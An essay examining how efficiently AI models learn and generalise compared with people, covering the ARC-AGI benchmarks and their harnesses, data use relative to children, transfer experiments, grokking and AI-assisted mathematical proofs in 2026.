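A person who opens an unfamiliar puzzle game can usually work out its rules within minutes. The ARC tests measure whether AI systems can do the same. They grew out of *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by François Chollet, then an engineer at Google. Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* phrases this as "how quickly can you learn new skills?"

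### Chollet's measure

For a single task, Chollet's formula comes to roughly

intelligence shown = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

*Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that the system can't get from the training examples and must work out for itself. *Priors* are the useful information the system had before it started learning, and *experience* is the useful information it received while learning. The full formula also accounts for how much skill the system reached and how valuable that skill is, and averages over a range of tasks.

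Suppose two programs master the same puzzle, which has a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.2 and scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second needs experience of 1.1 and scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. They end up equally skilled, but the first is four times as intelligent by this measure.

Chollet defined these quantities with Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can calculate exactly, so the formula can't produce a score for an actual model. The formula is more useful as a list of things for a test designer to control. Chollet's paper also introduced a test, which is now called ARC-AGI-1. Its puzzles require only knowledge that small children have, such as what an object is and how to count. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the solver sees only a few examples of it.

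In one of these puzzles, each example pairs a 3×3 grid with a 9×9 grid. Wherever the small grid has a coloured square, the matching 3×3 block of the large grid contains a copy of the whole small grid. The rest stays black. If the small grid has a red diagonal, the answer is three red diagonals that form a line from corner to corner of the large grid.

### From 33% to 91% on the grid puzzles

During the 2024 contest, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) then introduced harder puzzles in the same format. OpenAI's o3, which scored 53.0% on the old puzzles, scored 3.0% on the new ones. The average person's accuracy is also lower on the new puzzles, at 60% compared with 76% on the old ones, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The 100% often quoted for humans means only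 that at least one person solved each puzzle.

AI systems could solve most of the second set of puzzles less than two years after its release. ARC Prize (2025) reported that a system from the company Poetiq had reached 54% by December 2025. A year later, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), Yi-Chia Chen won the contest with 91.25% on hidden puzzles, up from 24% for the previous winner. Contest entries have to run offline on modest hardware, so Chen could not use a leading model.

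These scores are weaker evidence of general learning than they look. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objected that the puzzles are all of one narrow kind, because each has a single correct answer that follows from the simplest rule fitting the examples, and the solver never has to explore. Much simpler systems can also solve a fair number of them. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small transformer that learned only from the puzzles. He notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles without a neural network.

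Developers may also have trained their models on puzzles like these. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, warned of new forms of contamination. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, and one sign of contamination was that a model's reasoning matched digits to their correct colours when nobody had mentioned colours.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, requires the player to explore. It consists of 135 hand-made games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. A game labelled cd82 shows a container, some paint and a small target picture in the top-left corner. One action turns the container and another dips it. The player has to discover that the direction the container faces determines which side gets painted, then turn and dip it to recreate the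 target. Later levels of a game often add a new rule.

The score, *relative human action efficiency*, compares the number of actions a system uses on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A system gets 100% if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. Counting actions penalises brute force. One member of the team at Tufa Labs, an AI company, won an early version of the contest by trying any action that changed the screen. He told the podcaster Tim Scarfe that this method collapsed once the organisers began to score efficiency. Actions also correspond roughly to experience in Chollet's formula, since each one gives the player something new to learn from.

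The best verified score when ARC-AGI-3 launched was 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and found that they often identified an action's effect but not its purpose. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth action that it could turn the container and by its sixth that there was paint, but it never connected the two. GPT-5.5 misidentified the same game as a sand simulation.

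Winning a level could even reinforce a mistake. In another game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the theory that a click teleported its character. The game actually required pushing objects and matching their shapes. Because the first level could be won despite this mistake, Opus kept its theory and never finished the second.

### What the harness threw away

By July the best verified score was GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The result puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the poor performance to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could then see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game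 again each time.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square, the history could hold at most 42 screens. In one of the games ARC Prize examined, Opus 4.7 needed 227 actions to discover the new rule on the second level. By then, a player limited to 42 screens would have none left from the first level.

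OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between actions and replaced the deletions with summaries (compaction). On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The loss of earlier reasoning may also have caused some of the faults that ARC Prize had found in the spring. For example, GPT-5.5 kept changing its guess about what sort of game it was playing, from Tetris to Frogger to Pong.

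Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but distinguished them from general settings that any customer can use. He thought companies could use different settings if they reported both the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize now publishes results for both the Standard harness, which keeps only the model's own notes, and the Provider Adapter, which preserves its reasoning. These are the main scores on games that the foundation doesn't publish:

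| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | not reported |

The December figures come from Faisal's report of the results the foundation announced on the 4th. Astra's two September scores are its best in each harness, and their reasoning settings differ slightly.

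ARC Prize's figures for other settings help explain the gap. The September version of Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum with the Standard harness, but over 98% at both with the Provider Adapter. More reasoning seems to have made up for some of the lost memory, because the model could work out again what it had not written down.

The Standard harness therefore tests both whether a model can discover the rules and whether it can write notes that let it recover them later. The Provider Adapter mostly removes the need for notes. Since the weights stay frozen in both, the Provider Adapter's higher score is the better guide to whether a frozen model can learn a new game. The Standard harness's lower score may be more informative about long projects, where no harness could keep all of a model's reasoning and much would depend on its notes.

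### Harnesses that supply a method

Some outside teams went further and designed harnesses that included a method for investigating the games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything they had seen, and use it to plan their moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, this method scored about 99% on the public games. When a game scored below 80, they replayed it with the stronger model and kept the better result, which inflated the overall score a little.

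*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 85.1%. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with a harness it had first developed to speed up code on its chips, changing only the task-specific tools and scoring.

All of these results come from the 25 public games, which anyone can study. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), which describes a similar harness, warns that its tools may have been unintentionally tailored to these games, and calls the private games the decisive test. Even if the scores are as high on the private games, some of the credit belongs to the engineers who decided that the model should form a hypothesis, write it down and test it.

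GPT-6 Astra did not need such help. According to ARC Prize, it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them, which is almost exactly what the spring's models could not do. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

### A frozen model with a folder of files

The contest gives a more controlled view of what frozen weights can do, because its entrants describe how their systems work. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights, compressed to run on a single graphics card without internet access. For each game, an agent tries a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules. It keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and reusable scripts. When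 its context window fills, it continues in a new one with the same files.

Nothing else in the system learns while it plays. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games or give the agents a learned strategy for exploring. The entry scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Tufa Labs won the final ranking with 72.56%.

One of Frieder's selected submissions did change its weights, but only by swapping in a second set after six hours. He had trained that set by reinforcement learning on records of the agents at work. Some of that submission's skill may therefore come from practice at this kind of task, though not at the test games.

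Like the experiments on small networks, this result counts against the view that a frozen model can only retrieve what it learned in training. The rules of a hidden game were in neither the weights nor the prompt, so the agent must have found them by experiment. The result is less of a problem for Byrnes, whose doubts are about new concepts, because a rule such as "turn the container before dipping it" doesn't contain any new concepts.

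### Do models now learn rules as people do?

The best models now learn these games at least as efficiently as people, measured by the number of actions they take. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%, so a score near 100% is well above an ordinary player's. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". The 2026 scores count against any claim that the mainstream method as a whole had plateaued, but they don't strictly contradict Chollet's claim about pretraining, because these models also owe a good deal to reinforcement learning and to long reasoning when they are used.

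The comparison with people covers only the number of actions. A model may write thousands of words between actions, and Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000. A person has little reason to save keystrokes and may press a few just to see what happens. More importantly, the action count leaves out anything useful that a model learned before the game began. Chollet's formula includes that earlier learning in the denominator, with the priors and the experience.

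A sceptic can therefore reply that the developers trained their models on similar games. They had good reason to, since ARC-AGI-3 was one of the best-known tests that AI still failed, and 25 of its games were public and could be copied. ARC Prize (2026) answers that nobody can memorise games they have never seen. That rules out memorised answers, but not practice on games of the same general form. The hidden games use the same kind of screen as the public ones and draw on the same basic ideas, so they would be less new to a model that had practised on thousands of imitations than to a person.

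The results with outside harnesses suggest that such practice isn't the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, a month after the games, so its developers had little time to train it on them, although a few had been available earlier in a preview. It scored under 1% in the official test, but 50.2% on the public games with the harness described in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*. The model seems to have already had much of the ability, but needed a harness that preserved its reasoning. The big gains on Epoch AI's board game also came between July and October, which makes it more likely that models had become better in general at retaining and using what they learn.

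Even if practice on similar games explains part of the rise, that practice is still a kind of learning. A developer who used thousands of invented games to teach a model how to explore would be doing what Kirsch and colleagues did with scrambled digits, on a larger scale and still within mainstream deep learning. But it is unclear how far the skill would extend. The Kirsch network did poorly on harder images, and a model that excels at grid games could have a similar limit elsewhere.

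The most serious limitation of ARC-AGI-3 is that it does not test whether a learner can acquire new ideas, as a person does over years of studying plant diseases or category theory. To be fair to people from any background, its makers removed everything that requires schooling. The games call for new combinations of ideas that every player already has, such as turning, pushing, matching and reflecting. Byrnes's caveman Grog, who can do nothing with a thousand textbooks, could probably play them quite well once he got used to the screen.

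The games are also short. The 25 public ones have 183 levels in total, about seven each. ARC Prize describes carrying a lesson from one level to the next as continual learning, and it is a small example, since a game's second level may build on a rule from the first. But in the Standard harness the notes last for only one game, and the score doesn't measure whether a model becomes a better player over many games.

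### ARC-AGI-4

Chollet never presented a high score on these tests as proof of AGI. When o3 did well on the first of them in 2024, he wrote that ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI". The foundation he co-founded took a similar view of the scores it announced in December 2026. By Faisal's account, its team said that leading models can now work exhaustively through an open problem once somebody has formalised it, using the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring.

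It calls the remaining difference from people the invention gap. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027, is meant to consist of tasks that can only be solved with new ideas. Solving them would be much closer to the kind of discovery that Byrnes expects of a real learner. The test will also be harder to mark than a grid puzzle, whose designer knows the rule in advance. Its designers will have to recognise good ideas that aren't in the answer key, and be reasonably sure that those ideas weren't in the training data either.

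## Do models need more data than people and transfer less?

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever told Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he considered their most fundamental problem. This was about a year before the best models learned ARC's games in fewer moves than most people. He imagined two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does really well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are an even more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every programming problem ever set and then generate more to train them.

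Patel distinguished two claims. The first is that models need far more data than people, and the second is that they are harder to teach because what they learn in one setting often fails to carry over to another. A system can have one fault without the other. For example, a system that needed a trillion examples to discover Newton's laws, but could then apply them to anything that moves, would learn very slowly but transfer what it learned very well.

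### Counting the words

Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, including speech they overhear, according to the estimate used by Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. By the age of ten that comes to between 20 and 70 million. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, put the training data of many current language models at 10¹² to 10¹³ words. The ratio therefore lies between

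10¹² / (7 × 10⁷) ≈ 14,000 and 10¹³ / (2 × 10⁷) = 500,000

with something like 100,000 in the middle. Families differ a great deal, and developers rarely publish the size of their training data, so the true range may be wider. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives 100,000 to a million words a month for young children. If that rate continued to age ten, the ratio could be anywhere from 8,000 to 800,000.

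On any reasonable estimate, children hear far fewer words than the model has read. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a sceptical web page hosted by Wellesley College, deliberately overestimates by supposing that a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, which makes 105 million words by the age of four. At that rate, a ten-year-old would have heard 263 million words, and the model would still have read at least 3,800 times as many.

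But the model has learned much more than the child has. It can explain contract law in Portuguese, for example, and a good part of those trillions of words goes toward teaching it that range of subjects and languages. A fairer test would measure how much a network learns from only as many words as a child gets.

### Networks on a child's ration

The BabyLM competitions, which began in 2023, measure how well language models learn from limited data. Entrants train a model from scratch on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The tests include pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs near the tree bark" and "the dogs near the tree barks". The model should assign the correct sentence a higher probability.

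Warstadt and colleagues report that the best entries in the first competition outscored Llama 2, a model trained on trillions of words. On those tests, better design made up for having less than one ten-thousandth of the data. Many entrants tried giving their models easy sentences before hard ones, but this mostly didn't help.

The winner was a network that fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. This is a good way to learn grammar, but it doesn't produce a model that can hold a conversation. Frank told *MIT Technology Review* that toddlers begin to speak in sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, but if you train GPT-2, which writes text, on 30 million, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid" (Wilkins 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*).

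*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews three BabyLM competitions and several related studies. Models trained on about as much language as a child hears generally still did worse than people on tests of syntax, and making the data more like what children hear had mixed effects. Speech to children made up only about a tenth of the training text for the second competition's winner, and one of the third competition's winners used none.

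Bazin and colleagues also object that the models read their data many times. Ten passes over 100 million words make a billion words of reading, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organisers reply that people return to their memories. That seems a fair answer if the question is how much a learner can get from given information, since a second reading adds none, but it is weaker if the aim is to explain how children learn.

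At still smaller scales, networks learn little beyond local habits of speech. Feng and Frank trained small GPT-2 models on 100,000 words from the home of one child at a time, less than three weeks of listening. Each model predicted speech from its own child's home better than speech from other homes. About 95% of that advantage came from words missing from the training data, perhaps including family names and household terms. A simple program that counts sequences of up to five words reproduced most of the pattern. Mixing the speech of up to 18 children made the models better at predicting speech in children's homes in general, but did not clearly improve their grammar.

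### Children speed up

Children may need less data partly because they get better at using it. Frank analysed checklists on which parents had marked the words that 1,841 children could say, at several ages between 8 and 36 months. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow as a power of age:

odds = constant × age^κ

A κ of 1 means children learn equally from every hour of listening, and a larger κ means they learn more from later hours. Suppose a quarter of children say "spoon" at 20 months. At 22 months, 27% would say it if κ were 1, and 51% would if κ were 12. Frank's estimates of κ for children learning English, Norwegian and Japanese ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. A comparable measure stayed close to 1 for GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children.

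The difference matters for general learning, which requires earlier learning to make later learning easier. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" on one trip to the zoo. But the formula is based on age, and two-year-olds also have more mature brains and better control of their tongues than one-year-olds, so Frank can't separate those changes from learning to learn. He also tested small models of an old type. Larger models do acquire the ability to learn quickly, as the experiments on in-context learning showed, though he notes that they typically need vastly more data than a child gets before this ability appears.

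Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, reached a conclusion more favourable to networks. They recorded families at home for 12 to 14 hours a day and trained a separate network, starting from random weights, for each of eight infants. Each network was trained on the 6 to 27 million words from its child's recordings, in their original order. At the end of every simulated day, it also replayed speech from earlier days, roughly as a sleeping brain is thought to do. The networks first formed units resembling the sounds of English and then learned thousands of words, and each network's vocabulary growth closely followed its child's. The Russian science magazine N + 1, covering the study when *Science* published it in November, reported that networks given only part of the recordings learned far fewer words, and that networks without replay did poorly even when given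 plenty of speech.

This is good evidence that a network with no built-in knowledge of language can find words in one child's experience, but weaker evidence that it learns as the child does. A word counted as learned when the network could reliably predict its sequence of sounds, even if the network had not linked the word to a meaning. Raviv and colleagues also replaced the noisy recordings with clean synthetic speech made from automatic transcripts, which removed a problem that every infant has to solve. They fitted three settings, including the learning rate and the amount of replay, to capture the differences between children, so some of the close match comes from that fitting.

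### What the count leaves out

Sutskever accepts that what children inherit from evolution could explain a lot about sight and movement, since our ancestors needed both for hundreds of millions of years. He doubts that it explains how people learn mathematics or programming, which are far too recent. He told Patel that if people learn those well too, they "might have just better machine learning, period".

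*AI Learning Efficiency* adds that the genome is too small to hold anything like a library of text, and that genes don't vary with the language a child will speak. So evolution more likely gave us a way of learning than a store of knowledge. That seems right, but a way of learning may be more useful than a library. The argument also helps defenders of deep learning less than it first appears to, because if evolution found a compact learning rule that networks lack, that lack partly explains the ratio of 100,000.

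Yann LeCun's objection is that words are only a sliver of what a child takes in. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with the optic nerves carrying around 2 megabytes a second (he has also used a figure ten times higher). That makes

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

or about as much as 30 trillion tokens of text at four bytes each. Counted this way, the gap disappears. LeCun draws the moral that AI should learn from video, not that text models are efficient.

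But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what the eye sends each second repeats the second before, and Sutskever points out that a five-year-old spends most of the time in one house. Children born blind also become fluent speakers, so sight can't explain how children learn language from so few words. Sight may still help them learn what words mean. Scientific American describes a network that learned to connect words with objects from video recorded by a camera that one child wore. Wai Keen Vong, who led that study, thinks the right type of data could narrow the gap dramatically.

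LeCun has also remarked that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever thinks he could recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five, so those ten hours come on top of years of practice at seeing. Like Amodei's remarks about pretraining, this suggests comparing the ten hours only with what a trained model needs to learn one more skill.

Models look much better by that count. They now improve at Epoch AI's board game at roughly the rate people do, and they need fewer actions than most people in ARC's games. But those skills are small enough to fit in a context window and a set of notes. When a skill has to be trained into the weights, a model still needs a great many attempts, partly because it may get no feedback until the end of each one, whereas a learner driver, as Sutskever points out, can tell at once how badly she is doing.

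### Trading computing for data

Data efficiency also matters to developers because the supply of text grows more slowly than the supply of chips. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how much a network could learn from 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. They trained larger networks for more passes over the data, used much stronger weight decay than usual to discourage memorising, and averaged the predictions of several networks. They projected that this would match their standard recipe trained on about five times as much data. A single small network trained to copy the group kept most of the benefit of averaging.

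BabyLM's rules now encourage the same trade. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that they limit the number of words and passes but not the amount of computation. Its method runs text through the same layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding weights.

A fivefold reduction in the data needed is large for a company that is running out of text, but modest compared with a 100,000-fold gap. Closing that gap would take about seven separate improvements of that size, with their effects multiplied together.

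### Orbits without gravity

Transfer is harder to measure than the amount of training data. One approach is to train a network on data that follows a known law and check whether it has learned the law or only its usual consequences. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it could predict the next positions in new systems almost perfectly.

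Johannes Kepler could predict orbits too. Newton's law did more, because the same formula also covers tides and falling apples:

force = G × mass₁ × mass₂ / distance²

where G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. Vafa and colleagues gave their network a little further training on a new task, which was to state the force on a planet. A network that had organised its knowledge around gravity should have needed only a few examples. This one did badly. When they searched for the formula that best matched its answers, they got physically meaningless expressions, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

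They found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello, which tended to treat two different positions as alike if the same moves were legal in both. That is enough to predict a legal next move, which was all the networks were trained to do.

So near-perfect prediction doesn't show that a network has found the underlying law. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether a network could find one. The network saw only orbits and didn't need to work out forces to predict them, whereas Newton also had falling apples and tides to explain with the same law. Raventós and colleagues' small networks learned a general method only once their training tasks were varied enough, and orbits of one kind may have been too uniform.

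### A dispute about disks

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a much-debated 2025 paper, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple ran a similar test on finished language models. They gave reasoning models puzzles that they could make gradually harder. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and can never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The same method works for any number of disks. To move *n* disks, move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest to the target peg, and then move the *n* − 1 on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

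Anyone who knows the rule for solving the Tower of Hanoi should be able to apply it to ten disks as well as to three. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as disks were added. They wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size at which they failed. Putting the rule in the prompt barely helped. In a puzzle about ferrying people across a river, Claude went wrong after a handful of moves, although it could make about a hundred correct moves with the disks. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the river puzzle was rarer in its training data.

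Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with Claude's help and later described as partly a joke, but two of its points were serious. Some of the larger river puzzles have no solution, yet models were marked wrong for failing to solve them. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen disks, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves, they wrote it correctly.

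His third point, that the models had run out of room to answer, holds only for the largest puzzles. A ten-disk solution takes perhaps 10,000 tokens, and the models had 64,000. A simpler explanation for failure at ten disks is that small errors add up over any long task. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete the 1,023 moves without a mistake in about 36% of attempts. At 99% per move, it will succeed in about one attempt in 30,000. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves. In Firestone's terms, the test did not separate knowing the rule from carrying it out. The solvable versions of the river puzzle are better evidence for Apple's side, because the models failed long before such errors could build up.

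In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson and colleagues had a language model solve the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their harness supplied the strategy, asked for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among several answers. Because the model was given the strategy, the result is evidence about reliability, not about discovering rules. A better test of later models is whether they can work out rules that nobody gives them. The best of them now do this on ARC's hidden games, so the 2025 collapse is a poor guide to what later models can do.

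### A network that found the rule

In one set of experiments, it is clear what the network learned because researchers analysed its internal workings. Power, Burda and colleagues reported in *Grokking* (2022) that small networks trained on part of an arithmetic table sometimes memorised that part first and learned to complete the rest much later. One network got the training half of the table almost entirely right within a thousand steps but failed on the other half. After close to a million steps, with no new data, it got that half right too. They called this delayed improvement *grokking*.

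Nanda, Chan and colleagues then worked out what such a network was computing, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Theirs did addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 possible sums, and it trained on 30% of them. It turned out to be using trigonometry:

1. It represents each number as an angle. Each hour is 360/113, or about 3.2 degrees, so 100 is at 319 degrees and 20 is at 64.
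2. It adds the angles by a school formula, cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and a matching one for the sine. The total is 382 degrees, which is the same direction as 22.
3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the total. The cosine is largest when the difference is zero, and that happens at 7.

With one such clock, the neighbouring answer 8 would score 0.998 and the right answer 1, which is too close to tell them apart reliably. So the network runs several clocks at different speeds, and only the right answer scores well on all of them. On a clock that turns 35 times as fast, for example, the angle for 8 is wrong by 112 degrees and its score falls to −0.37.

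The network's training data contained no trigonometry. Nanda and colleagues also found that the rule formed gradually while test scores were still bad, and that the scores jumped when the network discarded what it had memorised. Training included weight decay, which favours a compact rule over a long list of answers.

Gradient descent can therefore find more than surface patterns, but accurate predictions don't prove that a network has learned a rule. Vafa and colleagues could find no such rule in the network that predicted orbits. The difference probably lies in what the training rewards. On the clock task, a compact rule was the simplest way to get every answer right, while predicting a planet's next position well may not require a theory of gravity. A language model trains on both kinds of material, so it is likely to learn some rules and some surface patterns. Its success at one task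 is then weak evidence that it will succeed at another that depends on the same principle, and researchers have to test the second task separately.

Grokking also suggests a way to address both of Sutskever's complaints, if researchers could trigger it early and on little data. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the independent writer Gwern proposes training networks with trillions of weights for relatively few steps, on small, varied and carefully filtered data, with very high learning rates. He expects such a network to remember few facts and to perform poorly until near the end of training, but then to generalise as people do. The brain fits this description fairly well, since it has roughly 100 trillion connections, learns from little data and remembers details poorly.

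The evidence on network size is mixed. Kim and colleagues got more out of a fixed amount of data by using larger networks, provided they discouraged memorising strongly enough. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, larger networks needed more variety before they switched from recalling to learning. Gwern rates his idea "unlikely" to be correct, though he gives it the highest mark for importance. He suggests trying it first on arithmetic and classifying small images.

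## Have models found knowledge that was not in their training data?

The network that learned clock arithmetic worked out trigonometry without being taught it, but people had known trigonometry for centuries. In 2026, language models proved theorems that nobody had proved before. An imitator should not be able to go beyond its sources, so these proofs look like good evidence that the models are more than imitators. The strength of that evidence depends on where the ideas came from and how the models found them.

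### Covering every edge twice

In graph theory, a graph is a set of points joined by lines called edges. A bridge is an edge whose removal would separate points that were connected. In the 1970s, several mathematicians independently proposed the *cycle double cover conjecture*, which is that every graph without a bridge has a collection of loops that together use each edge exactly twice. For example, if three roads, a, b and c, join the same two towns, the loops a–b, b–c and a–c together use each road twice.

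In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the conjecture in just under an hour. OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* gives the argument in three pages, starting from old results. The conjecture holds for all graphs if it holds for those in which three edges meet at every point. In the 1970s, François Jaeger and P. A. Kilpatrick also showed that each edge can be labelled with three binary digits, not all zero, so that the labels at every point add up to 000 (counting 1 + 1 as 0). For example, the three edges at a point could be labelled 100, 010 and 110.

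The model replaced each label with a pair of triples that differ by that label, choosing them so that each triple appears at a point either twice or not at all. For the roads, these pairs work:

- road a (100): 000 and 100
- road b (010): 100 and 110
- road c (110): 000 and 110

The edges that carry a given triple then form loops. Here 000 gives the loop a–c, 100 gives a–b and 110 gives b–c. Every edge carries two triples, so the loops cover each edge twice.

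Such pairs are easy to find at a single point, but hard to choose so that the points at the two ends of each edge agree on its pair. Each point can shift all its pairs by a triple of its own, so the problem becomes a set of linear equations in 0s and 1s. These equations have no solution only if some of them add up to 0 = 1. The model proved that this never happens by showing that the relevant total counts each edge once from each end and is therefore even.

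People wrote the prompt, which OpenAI published as *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”*. It told the model to assume that a proof existed, to use up to 64 agents, and to work for at least eight hours before giving up. Most agents were not to be told which approach looked best, and others had to try to find flaws in every candidate proof. The prompt listed mistakes to look for and some broad approaches, including "flow formulations", which include Jaeger's labels, but it gave no hint about the decisive step.

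Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, called the proof "short, elementary, and could have been discovered in the 1980s", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. He traced its core ideas to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger that OpenAI did not cite. He also doubts that the model came up with the strategy alone, since it generally starts by finding and reading related papers. *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* (Geelen, 2026) retells the argument in a few pages, as linear algebra applied to Jaeger's labels. The theorem is new, but the proof combines known methods and introduces no new concept.

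### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it has implications for how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, and there are 78,498. For primes below a number N, the hypothesis implies that the formula's error grows little faster than the square root of N, which is 1,000 when N is a million. The weaker *quasi-Riemann hypothesis* implies only that the error grows no faster than N raised to some fixed power smaller than 1.

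On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, as one of 377 results. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one did not, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn, one of the number theorists working to understand the proof, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It relied partly on techniques that he and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered.

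Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The human contribution was much larger this time. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta's report that Alpöge's proof took months of expert-guided work with Claude, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

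*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the proof. It builds on an argument by Stepanov that settled a counterpart of the hypothesis for function fields. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas from a simplified case. He guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Stepanov's argument needs multiplicity, which is hard to find among whole numbers. Claude proposed mimicking it with a chain of constructions called theta lifts, using √*X* of them for a sum of length *X*. A sum of length one million would therefore need a thousand in a row. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

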